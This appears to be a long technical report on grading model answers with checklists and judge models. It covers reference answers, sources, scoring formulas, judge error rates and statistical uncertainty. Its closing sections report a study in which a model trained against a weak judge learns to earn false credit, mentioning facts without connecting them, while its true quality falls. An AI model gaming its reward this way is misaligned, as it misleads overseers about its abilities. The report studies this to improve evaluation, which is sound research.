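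To find out which part of the marking material mattered, Lin had the six judges mark 12 of the questions again, once with only the official answer and once with neither the official answer nor the criteria. The table shows the ICC for each condition:

| | Judge sees the official answer | Judge does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the criteria | 0.880 | Not tested |
| Judge does not see them | 0.888 | 0.628 |

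Removing the criteria left agreement unchanged and raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. Removing both the criteria and the official answer lowered agreement sharply and raised scores by 0.074. The judges also became slightly less likely to recognise a correct answer, as the average score they gave the official answers fell to 0.957.

Lin concludes that nearly all of the judge's gain comes from the official answer. That may be true of these exam questions, but the study never tested criteria without an official answer, so it doesn't show that GDP.pdf's judge needs the reference answer. A checklist item such as "Fares rose in June" already contains the relevant part of the reference, so a judge marking from the items still has an answer key.

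The criteria Lin removed were also fairly simple. Six of the 12 questions had only one criterion, with a scale of levels, and the other six had two to four criteria. Three of the 12 were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judge with no guidance for them. This made little difference to the overall result, because the judges gave all six models' essays nearly the same mark under every condition.

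A more important limit is that no human marked any of the answers, so the study can show that the judges agreed with each other but not that they were right. The re-marking also covered few questions, and each judge marked each answer only once per condition.

People who mark with a model solution but no checklist can disagree widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal exams, describes 15 German practice exams, each marked by 15 or 16 people who had the model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points. In other results that Nagl reviews, a marking scheme brought GPT-5's marks closer to those of human markers than a sample solution did, and using both brought them closest.

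These results may differ from Lin's because legal answers are long and often have several defensible solutions, while many of the Taiwanese questions have short, fixed answers. The studies also measure different things, because Lin compares judges only with each other.

### Marking without a key

Lin's results suggest that an official answer helps because, without one, a judge has to answer the question itself before it can mark a response. After the official answer was removed, the judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer to check a response, the spread of scores between the models shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Reasoning effort also began to matter, and more effort brought the judges' scores closer to those they had given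 with the full marking material.

But a model that answers questions well is not necessarily a good marker. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), Lin, Wei and colleagues compared how well 11 models answered questions with how well they marked other models' answers. After allowing for whether the marked answer was correct, the correlation between the two abilities was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons. All the judges were too lenient. On average, the share of answers they marked as correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

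The team then had each judge use its own answer as the reference. This raised the correlation between how well a judge answers questions and how well it marks them by about 0.35 on average. But on one large set of multiple-choice questions, it improved marking only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer because the two differ.

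A reference from a stronger model is more useful to a judge than one it writes itself, provided the judge has clear instructions for using it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 fairly small or old models agreed with people about which of two responses to a request was better. The models agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference from GPT-4o and detailed instructions for comparing the responses with it. Two earlier methods that supplied the same kind of reference with less guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, and judges that wrote their own reference reached 73.3%.

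Weaker judges gained the most. Llama 3 8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. The average agreement between pairs of judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%. This fits Lin's finding that cheap and expensive judges give much the same scores when they have the same official answer. In both studies, the reference gives the judge knowledge it may lack.

### References that contradict what the judge knows

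A reference can only help if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving them deliberately wrong references. They took questions from four factual question sets and prepared two answers to each, one matching the original reference and one matching a false replacement. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference was Shere Khan and the replacement was Bing Russell.

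The judge marked both answers against each reference. Its task was to compare the answer with the reference, so when given the false reference it should have accepted Bing Russell and rejected Shere Khan. The table shows results for science questions, where the false reference was another answer of the same type, chosen at random.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with the original reference | 98.5% | 97.6% |
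| Correct verdicts with the false reference | 49.8% | 95.3% |
| Accepted an answer that matched the false reference | 14.0% | 98.8% |
| Rejected the original answer when the reference was false | 85.5% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected answers that matched the reference it was given. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference. Most of its remaining errors were accepting the original answer, which it did about 8% of the time when the reference contradicted that answer.

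The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the loss of accuracy. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that matched what the judge believed, the loss almost disappeared. Judges were more likely to ignore a reference naming a famous person than one naming an obscure person, and they followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly. False references also reduced accuracy less when they were more plausible, and with these GPT-4o gave the correct verdict 77.1% of the time on the science questions.

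Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. But asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, because it often reasoned that the reference was wrong.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that larger models were not reliably better, but some of the newer models with built-in reasoning did much better. On the science questions with random false references, Qwen3-30B gave the correct verdict 49.3% of the time, while the version trained to reason was correct 85.2% of the time.

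More recent judges seem to defer to the reference even when it is wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Giving the judges an official solution brought their marks closer to human marks. Giving them a false solution moved their marks further away, although they still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. All the answers came from GPT-3.5, so students' work might give different results.

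On multi-passage questions, a judge that relies on its own knowledge may reject an answer that correctly reports a surprising source, while a judge that always follows the reference will repeat any errors in it. Screening for questions that several models fail makes wrongful rejection more likely, because the answers to these questions often contradict common belief, and the judge may well share the belief that misled the other models.

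On GDP.pdf's titanium-pipe question, for example, a judge that behaved like GPT-4o might favour brad-point bits itself and reject an answer that followed the document, even when given the reference answer. An item such as "The answer does not recommend brad-point bits" should be safer, because the judge only has to decide whether the answer makes that recommendation, not whether it is good advice. Lee and colleagues did not test such items, so evaluators should check that their judge marks them correctly.

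### What the source texts add

A judge that can read the sources has some chance of telling a surprising reference answer from a wrong one. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much judges gain from reading the material that an answer is supposed to respect. All three work at a company, Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before running the experiments but kept them in a private repository, so readers cannot verify the dates. They tested 81 parts of those predictions, and 32 met the thresholds they had set.

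In one of their examples, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not give enough information to determine it. A judge given only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, the judge identified one that gives a price range per square foot. This matters for items like item 6 on the bus checklist, because a judge cannot tell from the answer alone whether the sources leave the question open.

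Kumar and colleagues tested this more widely on 1,100 claims that people had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored lower without the document than Gemini did with it.

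The source document has to be the right one. On another set of answers, the judge raised 12.4 false complaints per sound answer with no source, 7.5 with the true source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question. Even showing the judge the question can increase false complaints. In a test with short factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer and 54% when also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question leads the judge to produce its own answer and use that as a reference, which resembles what Lee and colleagues found.

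A judge may not need the whole source. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full text. It made slightly more false complaints with the excerpts. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer.

Short extracts are riskier for multi-passage questions. A search for sentences similar to a claim about Mastercard's bereavement leave might find the matching table row but miss the footnote that changes the date. But on one set of summaries of long documents, supplying the full document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

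A judge's mistakes do more damage when another model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers using a judge's comments. On an instruction-following test, the answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After comments from a judge that saw neither the instructions nor the requirements, they met 70%. When the models tried again without comments, their answers met 87%.

### One correct answer or one of many

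References and sources can both help the judge, so it seems sensible to provide both. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge news articles, each with a reference summary written by a person, and had it find sentences in other summaries that the article did not support.

| What the judge saw with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
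| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article made it much less likely to flag correct sentences, but adding the reference answer undid most of this benefit. The article had raised the judge's precision (the share of flagged sentences that were faulty), and adding the reference answer erased 82% of that gain. Repeating the experiment twice gave almost the same results.

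A reference summary contains only some of what a good summary could include. Suppose an article about a flood gives the death toll, the cost and the cause, and the reference summary leaves out the cause. If another summary correctly reports the cause, a judge comparing it with the reference will find no support for that sentence and may flag it. The article does support the sentence, but the judge seems to rely on the reference even when it has both. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one.

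On questions with a single correct answer, the same judge graded more accurately with the reference. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the reference nor the supporting text, 0.852 with the text and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the text raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. A fairer comparison is the share of false answers that the judge caught, which was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the text.

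These experiments used one judge and one dataset for each kind of task, and the experiment on single-answer questions was not among the advance predictions. The explanation is still persuasive: a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer, and can mislead when it is one of many. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same trade-off for short factual answers: without a reference, judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and with only a reference, they mark down correct answers missing from it. Averaging several judges doesn't correct this shared error.

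A reference did help Shi and colleagues' judges on open-ended requests, but those judges chose between two responses, so a response could differ from the reference and still win by being closer to it than its rival. A checklist judge marks each response separately, so a good but unusual response can lose marks for differing from the reference. Shi and colleagues also told their judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That may be a good way to keep chatbots concise, but it would penalise a valid argument that the expert had not thought of.

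Guidance does not always help judges rank open-ended work. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the judges also marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. Adding marking guidance did not bring their ranking closer to that of the human markers. Giving them sample essays with marks brought their average close to the human one, but their rankings still had almost no relation to the human rankings, which a comparison of averages alone would not have shown.

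In law exams, penalising an unexpected but valid answer is also a legal problem. Nagl explains that German examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, and warns that "a single reference also fixes one path". An item can name several acceptable paths, but Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders give proper credit for alternative solutions.

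### Choosing what to show for each item

Many multi-passage questions have some parts with one correct answer and others with several. Suppose the bus question also asks how much weekly ridership fell between February and August. A careful reader can work this out from the chart only to within 1,000 journeys. The answer must also argue whether fares caused the fall, which it could do in several ways.

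| Part of the answer | Acceptable answers | What the judge should see |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fall | 7,000 to 9,000 journeys a week | The item, with the range written into it |
| Month of the fare rise | June | The item, with the month written into it |
| Argument about the cause | Several | An item that describes what a sound argument must do, plus the passages and the chart data |
| Claims that no item covers | Anything the sources support | The passages and the chart data |

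The checklist item on the size of the fall should include the relevant part of the reference answer. Giving the judge an image of the chart instead would make it repeat the task that the tested model may have got wrong. A table of the values behind the chart would be safer than the image, if the evaluator has one.

The full reference answer is more likely to hinder the judge when it grades the argument. Suppose an answer argues that fares cannot be the main cause because most of the fall came before June. The reference answer compares the dates but doesn't give the share of the fall that came before June. A judge that relies on it might treat this claim as unsupported, but could check the claim if it had the monthly figures. If the evaluator includes the reference answer, the instructions should describe it as one example of a good argument and tell the judge to accept others that the sources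 support.

The judge can mark these parts in separate requests, so that the material for one part does not affect how it marks the others. If the judge repeatedly finds that the sources contradict a fixed value in an item, the evaluator should recheck the reference answer.

None of these studies tests this arrangement on multi-passage questions, but an evaluator could test it on a small set of answers that experts have marked. The judge would mark them with the checklist items alone, with the reference answer added, with the sources added, and with both added. The set should include correct answers that argue differently from the reference and wrong answers that sound like it. Otherwise, a judge that just rewards similarity to the reference could agree well with the experts.

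## Turning marked items into a score

Once a judge has marked every item, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. The choice of formula can decide which of two answers comes out ahead. Take two answers to the bus question:

- Answer X: "Ridership began to fall in March, fares rose in June, and two routes stayed closed from March to August. The higher fares caused the fall, although the sources do not allow an exact split between fares and closures."
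- Answer Y: "No. Ridership was already falling in March and fares did not rise until June, so fares cannot have started it."

X meets items 1, 2, 3 and 6 but gets the item 7 penalty for blaming fares. Y meets only items 1, 2 and 4 but reaches the right conclusion.

### Plain and weighted shares

The simplest score is the plain share of items met. If *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when the answer meets item *j* and 0 when it doesn't, and there are *K* items, then

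> plain share = Σ*g<sub>j</sub>* / *K*

On the six positive items, X scores 4/6, or 0.67, and Y scores 3/6, or 0.50. This formula gives a date the same value as the argument that the question asks for. A weighted share gives each item a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*:

> weighted share = Σ*w<sub>j</sub>g<sub>j</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>j</sub>*

Suppose the two inference items, 4 and 5, each have a weight of 3 and the others each have a weight of 1, for a total of 10. X now scores 0.40 and Y scores 0.50, so the weights alone put Y ahead.

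A weighted checklist can still give few points to what the question asks for. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research questions, gives each question 100 points. One question asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. The checklist gives 20 points for identifying the two sources, 50 for extracting the figures and 10 for adding up Meta's four quarters. An answer that does all this but gets the division wrong keeps 80 points, although the user asked only for the percentage.

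Aich and colleagues measure this weakness with "failure score retention", the largest share of the score an answer can keep when it fails one core item and meets all the others. If items 4 and 5 are the core items of the bus checklist, retention is 0.83 (5/6) with equal weights and 0.70 with the weights above.

The evaluator also has to combine scores across questions. Garre and colleagues calculate a share for each GDP.pdf question and average the shares, so every question counts equally. FinFIRST's unweighted score instead pools all 701 items in the benchmark, so a question with ten items counts twice as much as one with five.

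### Two treatments of penalties

The first way to apply a penalty is to subtract it from the positive points:

> score = (weights of positive items met − weights of faults present) / total positive weight

With a penalty of 3 for item 7, X scores (4 − 3)/10, or 0.10, and Y stays at 0.50. The second way is to give credit for each fault that the answer avoids:

> score = (weights of positive items met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight of all items

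The total is now 13. An empty answer scores 3/13, because it doesn't blame the fares.

| Rule | X | Y | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted share | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted, penalty subtracted | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted, credit for avoiding the fault | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Every item met, no fault | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Subtracting penalties and giving credit for avoided faults always rank answers to a single question in the same order. If *S* is the score with penalties subtracted, *P* the total positive weight and *N* the total penalty weight, the score with credit for avoided faults is (*PS* + *N*)/(*P* + *N*), which increases with *S*. Averages over several questions can rank models differently, however, because *N* varies between questions. Suppose one question has no penalties and another has equal positive and penalty weights. With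 penalties subtracted, model A scores 0.5 and 0.0 on them, and model B scores 0.2 and 0.4, so B has the higher average, 0.30 to 0.25. With credit for avoided faults, the scores on the first question stay the same, but A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.7 on the second, so A has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.45.

Most of the benchmarks discussed here that have weighted penalties subtract them from the score. These include HealthBench, ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) and *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead give credit for avoided faults when they use checklist scores to train models.

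Akyürek and colleagues also use the second treatment, but only to compare models on categories of items, such as legal accuracy. They use it there because, for some questions, a category contains only penalties, which leaves no positive points to divide by. They add that this treatment depends less on how items are worded. If an evaluator rewrites "gives the right date" as a penalty for giving the wrong one, subtraction lowers the average score even though the answers haven't changed.

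*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score. Models write a military planning brief from a packet of ten to twelve documents. The best model got 62% of items right, counting each avoided error as a right item, and scored 0.574 when items were weighted and penalties subtracted. Across models, briefs avoided roughly three quarters of the listed errors but met only 33% to 58% of the positive items, depending on how much inference the items required. Counting avoided errors as right items therefore makes the briefs look more complete than they are.

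In *GDP.xlsx*, an empty answer would meet a third of the items (263 of 791). Some of these items forbid an error, and others apply only under a condition, such as "if the response includes a tenancy, it should describe it correctly". Conditional items count as met when the condition doesn't arise. The benchmark ranks models by whether their answers meet every item, and each checklist has at least one item that requires some content, so an empty answer can't pass.

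Subtracting penalties can also push a score below zero. A bare "yes, higher fares drove passengers away" scores −0.30 on the bus question. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric raises any negative question score to 0, so a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one. PRBench applies a floor of 0 only to the model's overall average. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use no floor, because a floor would hide the errors that the penalties are meant to catch. A model that scores −0.30 on one question and 0.50 on another averages 0.10 without a floor and 0.25 with a floor on each question.

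An ordinary item can also carry a penalty. For three of its five aspects of quality, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives an item full points if the answer meets it, half if the answer partly meets it, none if the answer leaves the point out, and minus half if the answer gets the point wrong. This scores errors lower than omissions without needing a second item for the same mistake.

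Heavy penalties are risky if judges can't apply them reliably. Four military planners and the MA-Bench judge marked the same sample of items. On the 22 verdicts about the most serious errors, the judge marked the error as present in 45% of cases, while the majority of planners did so in 9%. Agreement was much better on positive items. Part of the disagreement came from confusion among the markers, because "pass" on a penalty item meant the error was present. The team later reworded some items. The sample is small, but each verdict on a most serious error changes the score by as much as a critically important positive item.

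### Strict passes and pass marks

The strict pass rate counts only the questions on which an answer meets every item and commits no listed fault. This may be the most relevant measure for someone who will act on an answer without checking it, but an answer that narrowly fails counts the same as a blank one.

A pass mark, such as FrontierScience's 7 points out of 10, is a compromise. Wang, Lin and colleagues asked the scientists who wrote the questions to calibrate them so that 7 or 8 points would represent a successful solution, so the threshold isn't arbitrary. On the bus checklist, this pass mark would fail both X and Y but pass an answer that missed only item 4, because that answer would score exactly 7 points. If both inference items had a weight of 4, the same answer would score 8 of 12 points, or 67%, and fail. An evaluator who considers an item essential can also require it, whatever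 the total.

FinFIRST shows how these choices affect a ranking. All scores come from the same answers to 123 questions:

| Model | Plain share of items | Weighted share | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 85.9% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 80.8% | 59.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.3% | 80.6% | 61.0% |

Claude Opus 5 leads on both shares and GPT-5.6 Sol leads on strict passes, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are concentrated in fewer questions. This is partly because GPT-5.6 Sol gave no valid answer to six questions, compared with one for Claude Opus 5, and a missing answer counted as failing every item. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on strict passes is only three questions in a single run, so it doesn't establish which model is better. Kimi K3's five-point lead over GLM-5.3 almost disappears when the items are weighted, and GLM-5.3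 is slightly ahead on strict passes.

### CLEAR: precision as well as recall

A positive item checks only that an answer contains something, whatever else it says. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called CLEAR that also takes marks off for additions. Its 11 long writing tasks, such as summarising the documents of a lawsuit, come from nine fields.

Each task has a fixed list of fields. A lawsuit summary has 26, including the cause of action and the remedy sought. A language model extracts what the answer contains for each field, or returns "N/A" if it contains nothing. The evaluators fill in the same fields from a human reference, usually with another model. For each field, a judge model then checks whether each of the two entries contains everything in the other. Precision is the share of fields where the reference's entry contains everything in the answer's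 entry. Recall is the share where the answer's entry contains everything in the reference's entry. Accuracy is the share where both are true, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The bus question could have six fields:

| Field | Reference | Answer | Answer's entry within reference? | Reference's entry within answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the fall | March | March | Yes | Yes |
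| Fare rise | June | June | Yes | Yes |
| Closures | Two routes, March to August | Two routes, March to August, to save money | No | Yes |
| Recovery | September, although fares stayed up | September | Yes | No |
| Main cause | Closures | Fares | No | No |
| Limits | No exact split possible | No exact split possible, as the chart has no figures for each route | No | Yes |

Precision is 3/6, recall is 4/6 and accuracy is 2/6. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or 0.57.

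The invented motive for the closures lowers the answer's precision, whereas an ordinary item about the closures would give the answer full credit. But the remark about the chart lowers precision just as much, although it is true and useful. Without the sources, CLEAR can't distinguish a fabrication from a valid point that the expert left out. It may also miss a fabrication that doesn't fit any field, such as a claim that ridership fell by half.

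The best of the 11 models Ruan and colleagues tested, all now old, had an average F1 of 26.8%, yet models produced some content for over 67% of the fields. When the models summarised companies' environmental and social reports, filling in more fields was associated with a lower F1. A score based only on whether the answer addressed each field would have been badly misleading. But F1 may be too harsh, because one extra or missing detail is enough to fail a long entry.

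An ordinary checklist can do something similar when the answer is a list. In 39 of the 70 GDP.xlsx tasks, one item requires every member of a set and another forbids anything else. For GDP.pdf's question about bereavement leave, the two items would be "names all five companies" and "names no other company".

### How marking errors add up

A small error rate on items can become a large one on questions. If a judge wrongly rejects a share *r* of the items that answers meet, and its errors are independent, then a perfect answer to a question with *K* items passes strictly with probability

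> (1 − *r*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If an answer must pass every item and *r* is 5%, a perfect answer to a ten-item question passes 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). With 30 items, the most in any GDP.xlsx checklist, it passes only 21% of the time. A perfect answer would still earn 95% of the items on average, and if the pass mark were seven items out of ten, it would pass 99.9% of the time. An error rate of 5% is realistic, since wrong rejections made up between 1.0% and 6.8% of all verdicts when Mahmoud and colleagues compared five judge models with the majority of a panel of stronger ones.

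Errors are rarely independent, and this can raise or lower the share of perfect answers that pass. If the judge rejected all ten items on one perfect answer in twenty and made no other mistakes, the error rate would still be 5%, but 95% of perfect answers would pass. If half the questions each had one badly worded item that the judge always rejected, the error rate would again be 5%, but 50% would pass. These are the highest and lowest pass rates possible for ten-item questions at that error rate.

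Wrong acceptances raise the strict pass rate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers from known parts, so the right verdict on each of ten items was known. On 180 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of absent items and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. If its errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass strictly 99% of the time, and an answer missing one item would pass about 10% of the time. If 20% of a model's answers were perfect, 40% missed one item and the rest missed many, its measured pass rate would be about 24% rather than 20%.

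Pass decisions are most prone to error when many answers score close to the pass mark. The answers in Zhu's set met about 5.5 items on average. The judge's pass decisions were right 96.1% of the time with a pass mark of four items, but 90.0% with a pass mark of six. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few items could prevent many of the mistakes.

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct an average share. If the judge accepts a share *a* of unmet items and rejects a share *r* of met ones, and the measured share is *m*, the true share is

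> (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

At Zhu's rates, a measured 0.60 becomes 0.55. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the text it grades, so rates measured on one system's output may not apply to another's. For example, a model that writes more vaguely than the answers in the calibration sample might receive more undeserved credit. The evaluator therefore needs expert marks on each system's answers before correcting that system's score.

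### Duplicate and correlated items

Two items that test the same thing give it twice the weight. If the bus checklist also had an item reading "fares rose too late to have begun the fall", with a weight of 3, the order of events would account for 6 of 13 positive points instead of 3 of 10. Y's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.62 with no change to the answer. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours loses to a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

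The simplest remedy is to delete duplicates. Akyürek and colleagues forbid them in PRBench so that a model doesn't lose marks twice for one mistake. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write items in several roles. It deletes only exact copies, because it treats similar items from different roles as a sign that the point matters. That is a weak sign when one model plays all the roles. If a point matters more, it is clearer to give one item a higher weight.

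An evaluator can also fix the weight of each category in advance. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets, a category's share of the score stays the same however many items it contains. On the bus checklist, the evaluator could reserve four points for facts and six for inferences. If "two routes stayed closed from March to August" were then split into three items, each fact would be worth less, but the facts would still total four points.

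Correlated items are harder to deal with. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes adjusting weights so that groups of items with correlated verdicts don't dominate the score. However, items can be correlated without being redundant. Strong answers will often meet both item 4 and item 5, although one is about the order of events and the other about the recovery. Reducing their weights would weaken the part of the checklist that tests inference. The practical gain also seems small. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared ways of combining the same item verdicts and found that neither this kind of weighting nor grouping the items into a hierarchy consistently improved accuracy.

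### Uncertainty over questions and runs

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those it could have asked, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. If pass rates vary between questions with variance *σ*²<sub>questions</sub>, and results vary between runs of the same question with variance *σ*²<sub>runs</sub>, then for *Q* questions and *R* runs of each,

> standard error² = *σ*²<sub>questions</sub>/*Q* + *σ*²<sub>runs</sub>/(*QR*)

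More runs reduce only the second term. If the variances are 0.12 and 0.09, the standard error with 70 questions is 5.5 percentage points for one run and 4.4 for five. With 140 questions and one run, it is 3.9, and this takes 140 answers rather than the 350 needed for five runs of 70 questions.

GDP.xlsx uses √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*Q*) as an upper limit for the standard error, where *p* is the pass rate and *Q* is the number of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts on 70 tasks, so its standard error is at most 5.8 points and a 95% interval runs from roughly 27% to 50%. Treating the five attempts at each task as independent would give 350 observations and a standard error of 2.6 points, which is too small if some tasks are consistently easier than others.

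Items from one question are not independent observations. MA-Bench has 1,257 items but only ten scenarios. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues first average the runs within each scenario, then bootstrap the score by repeatedly drawing ten scenarios at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating it. The resulting intervals extend about 0.08 either side of the score, which is too wide to separate models ranked next to each other.

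It is better to compare two models by the difference in their scores on each question, because a hard question lowers both. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of research systems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the 95% intervals were 0.640 to 0.741 for Google's system and 0.569 to 0.670 for OpenAI's. The intervals overlap, but the gap was significant in a test on the paired differences (*p* = 0.003).

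The judge also adds variation to the score. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts on close cases can change between runs even when the judge's version is fixed and its randomness setting is zero. It recommends running the judge at least five times and reporting intervals that account for variation from both the runs and the choice of questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, with the randomness setting at 1, single judgments changed 13.6% of the time on average, and calculates that 13.6 outcomes on a 100-question benchmark would be incorrect in each run. This overstates the effect on the total score, because some changes turn a fail into a pass and others do the reverse. If the changes were independent and equally likely in either direction, the total would typically move by about 3.7 questions (√13.6), which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with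 close scores.

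## Items marked as met when they are not

A judge model gives false credit when it marks an item as met but the answer does not meet it. For example, an answer to the bus question includes when fares rose and when the routes closed, but not when ridership began to fall, and the judge still marks item 1, "The fall began in March", as met.

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject an item that an answer meets. General measures of a judge's consistency don't distinguish between the two mistakes. Zhu points out that evaluators can tell which one a judge makes more often only by comparing its verdicts with known correct ones and reporting a separate rate for each mistake. The distinction matters most when developers use the scores to train a model.

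### How training multiplies false credit

Developers use checklist scores to train models through reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the training program makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The program uses only the scores, so it reinforces an answer with an item wrongly marked as met as strongly as an answer that earned the same score.

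Suppose 10 of every 100 answers to the bus question use the September recovery as evidence for the closures, as item 5 requires. Another 40 mention the recovery and the closures without connecting them, and the judge wrongly marks the item as met for a quarter of these. The judge has made only 10 mistakes in 100 verdicts, but half of the 20 answers it marked as meeting the item don't meet it. Mentioning two facts is easier than connecting them, so the model may well learn to mention facts without connecting them, and then write more of the answers that the judge gets wrong.

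### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own checklist. They did this twice for each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run.

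A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers with the same checklists but had no influence on the training. Every 25 training steps, the team used 300 test questions per subject to find newly credited items, which the training judge marked as met now but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these that the whole panel rejected:

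> share rejected = Σ*wnr* / Σ*wn*

Here *w* is an item's weight, *n* is 1 if the item is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and *r* is 1 if all three panel models reject it and 0 otherwise.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Two larger versions of the model, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed the same pattern. Their share of rejected items also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

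These percentages cover only newly credited items, so they don't mean that 65% of all the credit was false. The measure also includes items that the judge grades inconsistently, because a chance change from "not met" to "met" counts as new credit. Once a model stops improving, it makes few real gains, so chance changes make up more of the new credit. The share of rejected items could then rise even if the judge's error rate stayed the same.

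The team's results on HealthBench don't have this problem, because a different judge scored the answers there, using physicians' checklists. The model trained on medical questions with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The later training with the weak judge therefore seems to have made the answers themselves worse.

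The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, on answers from older models. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81, and the strong training judge scored 0.80 in both subjects. The weak judge scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge, so some of the credit it rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved. It may also have missed errors that all the judges share, like those Rao and Callison-Burch found. The team requires a unanimous rejection partly to keep its estimates low. It had the resources for only one training run per condition.

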